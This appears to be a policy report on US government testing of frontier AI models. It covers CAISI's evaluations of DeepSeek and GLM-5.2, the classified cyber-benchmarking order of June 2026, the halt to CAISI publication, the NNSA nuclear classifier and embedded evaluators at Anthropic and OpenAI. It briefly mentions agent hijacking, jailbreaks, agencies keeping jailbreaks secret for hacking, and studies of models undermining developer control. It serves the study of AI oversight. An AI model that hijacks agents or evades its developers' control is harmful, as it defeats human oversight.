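| Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading ones |

NIST claimed that DeepSeek models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", but the cost result compares only one pair of models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the cheaper American model as GPT-5 mini. DeepSeek's model cost about one and a half times as much (1 / 0.65 ≈ 1.5). South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) and other coverage repeated the general claim that Chinese models lag on cost. According to iHLS, CAISI matched the models by performance instead of size, which makes sense for a buyer who needs a given quality. A comparison with GPT-5 or Opus 4 might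 have favoured DeepSeek on cost.

NIST's announcement gives the hijacking result only as a ratio, without the underlying rates. "Twelve times as likely" could mean 12 percent against 1 percent, or 60 percent against 5 percent. If DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as the American models, the American models must have repeated some too. CAISI tested for these narratives with 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese.

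The AI developer Eric Hartford called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he correctly points out that CAISI found no backdoors or spyware, but in its announcement NIST had criticised the models for weak security and censorship, not for spying. Hartford also has an interest in the dispute, because he makes models without the usual safeguards.

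Hartford's better objection is that CAISI left out other open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and the French company Mistral's. Unlike GPT-5, DeepSeek's models are Chinese and have weights that anyone can download, and Hartford thinks DeepSeek also spent less on safety training. Any of these differences could explain the weak safeguards. CAISI did include one American open-weight model, gpt-oss, which Hartford himself calls easy to jailbreak, but one model isn't enough to show which explanation is right. The cause doesn't matter to a company choosing between DeepSeek and GPT-5, but it does matter if a minister cites the result as evidence about Chinese AI in general.

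Lutnick called CAISI's report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's staff were more cautious. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates* notes that they described the results as preliminary and not as an endorsement of any model.

The choice of what to test was political. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish evaluations as appropriate. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* counts 17 tasks from that plan and lists "foreign political bias" among the things CAISI measures. Hartford rightly complains that CAISI did not test American models for American bias. The 94 percent figure may be accurate, but it reached the public because the White House had decided whose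 models to examine.

### Later tests of Chinese models

A later report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), gives more detail on whether CAISI measures fairly. It covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI ran the model on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings. To rule out mistakes in its set-up, it reproduced the developer's own results on two benchmarks, a check NIST also describes in CAISI's May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the mathematics tests CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied, although it could have made the model look worse by leaving the prompt out, since scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

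Hartford had also objected to the private benchmarks because outsiders can't reproduce the results. The GLM-5.2 report shows what CAISI gains from them. Its software tests include the public SWE-Bench Verified and CAISI's own private PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

| Software test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75.3% | 81.0% | 5.7 points |
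| PortBench (private) | 41.7% | 78.0% | 36.3 points |

PortBench may simply measure the differences between strong models better. But developers can train a model on public test problems, deliberately or by accident, which makes the model look better than it is. Hartford is still right that outsiders have to trust CAISI about the larger gap.

Several findings were favourable to the Chinese model. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it, although it was weaker than the closed American models against attacks CAISI developed specially. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Its hacking ability matched that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. This roughly agrees with AISI's separate estimate that leading open models lag by four to seven months in hacking. These results were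 not obviously convenient for Lutnick, who had said the year before that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind".

### The order of 2 June 2026

Anthropic released Mythos to a limited group of organisations in April 2026. The Trump administration, which had promised to leave AI companies alone, then spent weeks arguing about how to respond to the model's hacking abilities. Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing.

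The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The agencies must consult NIST about the design, but the order does not mention CAISI.

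A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before a limited release to other trusted partners, whom the two sides can choose together. The order expressly rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence or permit.

There are good reasons to keep such tests secret, as with CAISI's private benchmarks. But the order covers only cyber capabilities, so it creates no equivalent process for biological weapons or for models that escape human control.

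The order is also unclear about who decides who can see the results. The agencies are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. The law-firm analysis on Mondaq takes "determination" to mean the decision on whether a model is covered. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, understood it to include the decision on sharing. If Budd is right, an intelligence official controls which outsiders can read the assessments.

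Mondaq adds that earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days, and that the order sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Its lawyers expect participation to be close to compulsory in practice, because refusing could attract scrutiny. The government soon showed that it had other ways to stop a release. A letter from five Democratic senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export-control powers on 12 June to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. The department lifted the last restrictions 18 days later.

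On 3 August, two days after the deadline for the new process, the senators wrote that many questions about it remained, including what each agency, such as CAISI and the NSA, was responsible for and whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking. Officials had cited an undisclosed security concern for the June restriction and later described the concern as a narrow jailbreak. Outsiders therefore had little chance to judge whether it justified shutting down the models.

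### The halt to publication

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. Cairncross's office later asked AI companies to withhold models from AISI. The article, which also appeared in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said that CAISI was still testing models internally, and that the White House had made it remove the May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. In the statement the newspaper quoted, a White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction to stop publishing.

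The sources described a struggle over who should test AI. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing, and that Cairncross wanted more control. OpenAI argued for a stronger CAISI, perhaps because it believed in public testing, or because it preferred a civilian tester it already knew over the NSA.

Members of both parties objected. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd supported a role for the NSA but asked that CAISI's research be made public "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that outside researchers build on CAISI's work and that its reports help companies avoid unsafe Chinese models.

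Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask why officials had blocked CAISI's reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 report supports this complaint, because it has sections on capabilities, hijacking and safeguards but none on censorship. CAISI's earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking had included a measure of agreement with the Communist Party, according to NIST.

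Budd and Khanna both emphasised Chinese models, and Khanna also asked how the administration justified blocking the reports. Neither asked specifically for CAISI's results on American models, although American companies supply the models it tests before release. Even if the White House had granted every request in the two letters, the public might have learned little more about American models.

CAISI still published some work after the halt began in June. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but quotes Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so CAISI must have finished the published version more than five weeks after the *Journal*'s article. NIST also lists a July assessment by CAISI and AISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI. Khanna's complaint about the halt quotes this assessment, which CAISI published during the halt and which found that the model's safeguards "did not prevent it from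 attempting cyber exploit development".

No later evaluation by CAISI is publicly known. In late November the centre's page still listed the GLM-5.2 assessment as its latest news, but the page omits the joint work on Kimi K3, so it is incomplete. On 8 November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) said the centre had stopped publishing its research. That description fits the months after July better than it fits June and July. Scale AI, which NIST lists among CAISI's partners, released a benchmark called DualChem in October 2026, but a partner's publication is not evidence that CAISI could freely publish its own findings.

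The reported reason for the halt does not explain this pattern very well. If CAISI had to wait while agencies implemented the order, its reports should have resumed after the 1 August deadline, but the two known exceptions to the halt came before it. Officials may have allowed reports on Chinese models and blocked those on American ones, but that would not explain the lack of reports since.

Leadership turnover at CAISI may be part of the explanation. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Some officials linked his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then ran CAISI as well as NIST. An office without a permanent leader might publish less even if nobody had forbidden it to publish.

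### Closer to the White House

The Associated Press (AP) also reported in November that officials had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. AP did not name the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI.

Critics told the agency that the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closer contact could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. That hope is reasonable, because a small office several levels below the Commerce Secretary is easy to ignore, and after AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the government put more money into AI testing and the prime minister acted on AISI's advice. But AISI also kept publishing. If CAISI could only advise in private, it would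 find it harder to show Congress or the public that officials had ignored it.

CAISI needs money. The Associated Press puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. The news site Transformer had earlier put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. The two ratios probably rest on different totals for CAISI. If AISI receives about $80 million, as the first ratio implies, a ratio of six would give CAISI a little over $13 million. By either estimate, CAISI has much less than AISI to spend on testing models from the largest American AI companies.

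Trump brought the intelligence agencies further into AI policy on 4 October, when he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's approach. According to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. His co-leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. None of them comes from the Commerce Department. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. According to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, Clayton's job includes planning responses to "SI-enabled threats".

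Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that these appointments framed model safety as a national security matter to be decided in secret, at the expense of privacy and civil rights. The Force is a coordinating body, though, and isn't known to run tests or to have taken control of CAISI. Its leaders also include a consumer protection regulator.

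The administration also relies on companies to check themselves. In September several of them signed a voluntary agreement on safety controls. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), an article on the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reports that by early December they had promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027 to review whether the companies are keeping the agreement. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role this left for government testing. CAISI could check the auditors' results, but only if companies kept giving it their models and it was allowed to report disagreements.

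### Who controls the work

CAISI now works alongside a classified process with different rules.

| | CAISI's own evaluations | The classified process under the June order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the subject? | The White House and the Commerce Secretary set the main tasks; American companies decide which unreleased models to provide | The order limits it to cyber capabilities; security agencies set the tests, and companies decide whether to take part |
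| Who could publish? | CAISI until June 2026; since then it has reportedly needed to follow White House instructions | The order gives nobody a duty to publish; agencies may share results with developers and researchers |
| Who outside could check the work? | Anyone can download the Chinese models and repeat the public tests, but not the private ones | People with clearances and permission; the order provides no role for independent experts |
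| What happened to unwelcome findings? | CAISI published some good results for Chinese models; no report devoted to an American model's failings is known from 2025 or 2026 | Not known |

The evidence of an effect on CAISI's research questions is strong, because the instruction to examine Chinese models for propaganda is in a public plan. An effect on publication is likely, but the evidence depends more on anonymous sources, supported by the lack of known evaluations since July. There is no comparable evidence of an effect on findings. Budd and Khanna did not accuse anyone of changing a result, and the critics quoted by the Associated Press described what they feared might happen. CAISI's published comparisons include American models' hacking scores, with Mythos Preview far ahead of GLM-5.2 at building exploits. But such a score may suit the developer, as with AISI's hacking reports, so publishing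 it is weak evidence of what CAISI would do with a result that embarrassed an American company or the White House.

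## Arguments for and against security agencies evaluating frontier AI

Security agencies are best placed to evaluate a frontier model when the danger involves their own secrets, as with nuclear weapons. Letting them judge a model's hacking ability is much harder to justify, because an agency that breaks into foreign computers may want that ability for itself. Other evaluators avoid this conflict, but they depend on someone else, usually a minister or an AI company.

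### The nuclear example

Evaluators need classified knowledge to judge a model's advice about nuclear weapons. If the model produced a workable design, the transcript would be dangerous, so the test also needs cleared staff and secure computers.

Anthropic says it dealt with this by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the American nuclear stockpile, and the Energy Department's laboratories. NNSA staff spent a year in a secure environment trying to draw dangerous information out of the company's Claude models. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, written at a classification level that allowed them to share it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories.

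NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic generated hundreds of prompts from NNSA's examples, and NNSA checked whether the classifier labelled them correctly. The classifier flagged 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly.

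These figures imply that most of the prompts were harmful. If *h* is the harmful share, all the errors came from harmful prompts that the classifier missed, so

*h* × (1 − 0.948) = 1 − 0.962, which gives *h* ≈ 73%.

In a test of 300 prompts, about 80 would have been harmless. Even if the classifier raised no false alarms on those, its true false-alarm rate could be nearly 4 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Even a low false-alarm rate matters because harmful conversations are rare in real use. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful and the false-alarm rate is 1 percent. Among 100,000 conversations, the classifier would correctly flag about 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

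When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real conversations, it wrongly flagged some that were only about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test queries from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running.

NNSA's work with Anthropic is a good case for letting a security agency help. NNSA had knowledge that Anthropic could not get elsewhere, and it has no reason to want a chatbot that teaches strangers about nuclear weapons. But Anthropic's announcement includes the classifier's scores and leaves out NNSA's findings on how much Claude knew about those weapons. There are obvious reasons to keep the findings secret, but they are the main result of a year's evaluation.

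### Influence on officials

Officials may also act more readily on advice from an agency they trust. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the Commerce Department's restrictions took it offline in June 2026. CAISI's results apparently had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers and several business leaders. No one in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI.

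The NSA might have had more influence. But AISI, a civilian body, has influence in Britain, so an evaluator doesn't have to be a security agency for officials to listen to it. Access to officials also doesn't make advice better, as Leon Gouré's briefings on the Viet Cong showed.

### Neglected subjects and secret tests

One objection to relying on security agencies is that they concentrate on hacking and weapons. The classified process that Trump ordered in June covers only hacking. An agency that knows how to attack a network has no particular reason to ask whether a model treats job applicants unfairly, or whether AI companies are losing control of their own research.

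Several sponsors could ask for a wider range of studies than one. But most of the agencies in CAISI's TRAINS taskforce deal with defence, weapons or domestic security, and adding more like them would help only a little. An evaluator would gain more from money it could spend on subjects it chose itself, as Frank Stanton wanted for RAND.

Outsiders also can't reproduce a secret test. The usual reply is that an agency can publish its methods and withhold the dangerous details. The nuclear classifier shows that this is possible, since readers learned how the test worked and how the classifier scored. But readers can't tell how difficult the prompts were, and easy prompts would make even a weak classifier score well.

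An agency could publish more without revealing secrets. It could report how many tests it ran, how it chose them, and how the same model did on public benchmarks. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the test questions beforehand, so that a reviewer with security clearance could later confirm that nobody had changed them. The most useful check would be a review by a second cleared team that had a different sponsor and access to all the raw data. The missile-defence reviewers of 1998 did not process the raw data.

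### Using a capability and judging its danger

If the NSA finds a flaw in a widely used operating system and tells the maker, the maker can release a fix that makes everyone who installs it safer, but the NSA loses a way into foreign computers. If the agency keeps the flaw secret, it can exploit the flaw until someone else finds it. The NSA kept a Windows flaw secret and built a hacking tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. The tool leaked, and in 2017 hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals even though Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier.

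A tester at a security agency who finds a way past an AI model's safeguards can tell the developer, which protects the public, or keep it secret so that the agency can use the unrestricted model for its own hacking or attack foreigners who rely on the model. For example, a method of hijacking AI agents that run on a Chinese model would be valuable to American intelligence.

The agencies also buy AI. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a directive from the same month as the June order calls for deeper partnerships between the agencies and AI companies. Being a customer could bias an agency's judgment in either direction. It might overstate a model's danger to keep the model from others while using its own early access, or understate the danger to avoid troubling a supplier. An outsider who saw only the rating could not tell whether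 the agency had overstated the danger, understated it or reported it honestly.

The American government already has a committee that decides whether to disclose software flaws, and civilian departments such as Commerce sit on it. It could handle flaws in AI models the same way. If models become good at finding flaws, rivals will also find the same ones sooner, which weakens the argument for keeping them secret. A flaw that others have a 5 percent chance of finding each year has an 86 percent chance of staying secret for three years (0.95³). If the yearly chance of discovery is 30 percent, the chance of staying secret that long falls to 34 percent (0.7³).

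Another remedy is to separate the testers from the people who use hacking tools. Complete separation would make the tests worse, because testers learn from those people what a real attack requires. It would be better to let operational staff help design a test but give them no say in the rating. Under the June order, however, the NSA's director makes the decision and is responsible for spying as well as defence, so separate teams below the director would not remove the conflict. Requiring the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA to agree to each rating would help more than the consultation the order requires.

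The NSA is not known to have hidden a flaw it found while testing an AI model, or to have changed a rating to suit its operations. But its tests under the order are new and classified, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it has done neither.

### Whom the other evaluators depend on

| Evaluator | Depends on | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civilian agency, such as CAISI | Politicians for money, companies for models | Can study many subjects and publish | Politicians can silence it or choose its targets |
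| FFRDC | The agency that sponsors it | Has cleared specialists and no product to sell | The sponsor usually sets the question |
| Private evaluator paid by companies | Its customers | Can hire quickly and work with several companies | A harsh report could cost it business |
| Outside evaluator placed inside a company | The company for access, and sometimes for money | Can examine training and unreleased models | The company can limit what it sees and publishes |

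Most of the Energy Department's laboratories are FFRDCs, so the nuclear work already combined a company, an agency and FFRDCs. That combination seems a sensible model for other dangers that require secret knowledge, such as biological weapons. But an FFRDC evaluating hacking ability under NSA sponsorship would still answer to an agency with an interest in the result.

Private evaluators have a different problem, because the companies they assess may also be paying them. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reprint of a CNBC report, quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian as asking, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" For example, the consultancy Accenture was Anthropic's first "embedded evaluator", the industry's term for an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic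 have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, but it also has an interest in protecting the joint business.

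Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo argues that some of the worst dangers arise earlier, while a company is using an unreleased model internally. A final test could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how well the company monitors its models. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it evaluates models and wants to do this work, but the argument is strong. It also applies to government evaluators if they see a model only a few weeks before its release.

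### What the September pledges have produced

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to giving independent evaluators access like an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same. By late November, the two companies had given outsiders noticeably different terms.

Anthropic's main evaluator is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes six METR employees with company computers, office space, and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

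Some outside evaluators get less access than others. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it gives outsiders deep access because it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Governments give much the same reason for using advisers with security clearances.

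METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence so far on how such access works. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the work had begun well before the pledge and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and reports METR's uncertain estimate that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from using AI. In informal polls, employees had estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, which suggests it was not just repeating what it heard inside the company.

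Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both reasons may be true, but outsiders can't tell why a given passage was redacted, which is also a problem with defence reports. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's own findings depended on it. Readers of censored defence reports often aren't told this much. A security agency could give its evaluators the same right without revealing any secrets.

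Anthropic may not have minded the main finding much. It was awkward given Amodei's call for a slower pace, but the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like fast progress. METR's disagreement with Anthropic's risk report is a better test. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in July were low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early warning threshold. Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing this.

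OpenAI's programme began badly when the company dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Other staff who believe them may avoid evaluators even if nobody tells them to.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Under Apollo's terms, as given in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't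 publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the pilot's limits and says the access is not "employee-like". The six-week project starts in early December. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant their requests for further access, and can request redactions. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models that outsiders most need embedded evaluators to examine.

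Critics therefore say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that METR's study will be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI acknowledged the narrower scope in its announcement.

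As Mowshowitz points out, the Goodfire agreement looks more like ordinary contract work, because the main readers of the results are OpenAI's own researchers. He still welcomes the programme because OpenAI set it up voluntarily and the evaluators are credible. That seems fair, but as of late November none of the four was known to have published findings from it.

These agreements give evaluators a kind of access to AI development that no government tester is publicly known to have. But the agreements are voluntary, so METR and Transluce have only what the companies agreed to provide, whereas a bank examiner can demand records by law. Neither organisation can replace NNSA on nuclear weapons, because the agreements don't give them access to classified government information.

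### Proposals in Congress

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. According to Transformer, CAISI has about $15 million this year, including half of a $10 million loan. The House science committee worked through the bill in the last week of June 2026. Lawmakers tried to add more money, but a House rule stopped them from exceeding the appropriations committee's ceiling. The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should have more powers and leave NIST.

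Establishing CAISI in law would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. This might not have prevented the halt to publication in June, unless the law had also given CAISI a right or duty to publish. The staff cuts at the Pentagon's test office suggest that the law would need to protect CAISI's staffing too.

The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, goes further by authorising $100 million for CAISI and moving it out of NIST, though not out of the Commerce Department. CAISI would license and oversee private organisations that audit AI models. Frontier companies would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. An auditor could lose its licence for poor work, which would give it a reason to resist pressure from the company. But if companies choose and pay their own auditors, they can still look for a lenient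 one. Letting CAISI assign the auditors and collect the fees would address that more directly.

By July the draft had not been introduced in Congress. Most Democrats thought its limits on state AI laws were too broad, and this had nearly ended its chances in the current Congress. Its authors were trying to pass parts of it separately. Neither proposal is known to have become law since.

Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, Defense or State Department, because the Commerce Department's duty to promote growth can conflict with safety. Transformer wrote in July that such a move was unlikely any time soon. The Energy Department has secure facilities and nuclear expertise, but it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The Defense Department would be the worst choice for testing hacking and military uses, because it would be judging tools that its own forces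 want. Leaving CAISI in a civilian department and lending it specialists from security agencies would keep most of the expertise and avoid much of the conflict of interest.

None of these changes would necessarily reach models that companies use only internally. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked the Treasury Secretary how a "FINRA for AI" might oversee such models, but did not put the idea forward as a bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). FINRA is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Its member firms fund it and a government regulator supervises it, but brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. An AI version could therefore demand access that METR now has to negotiate.
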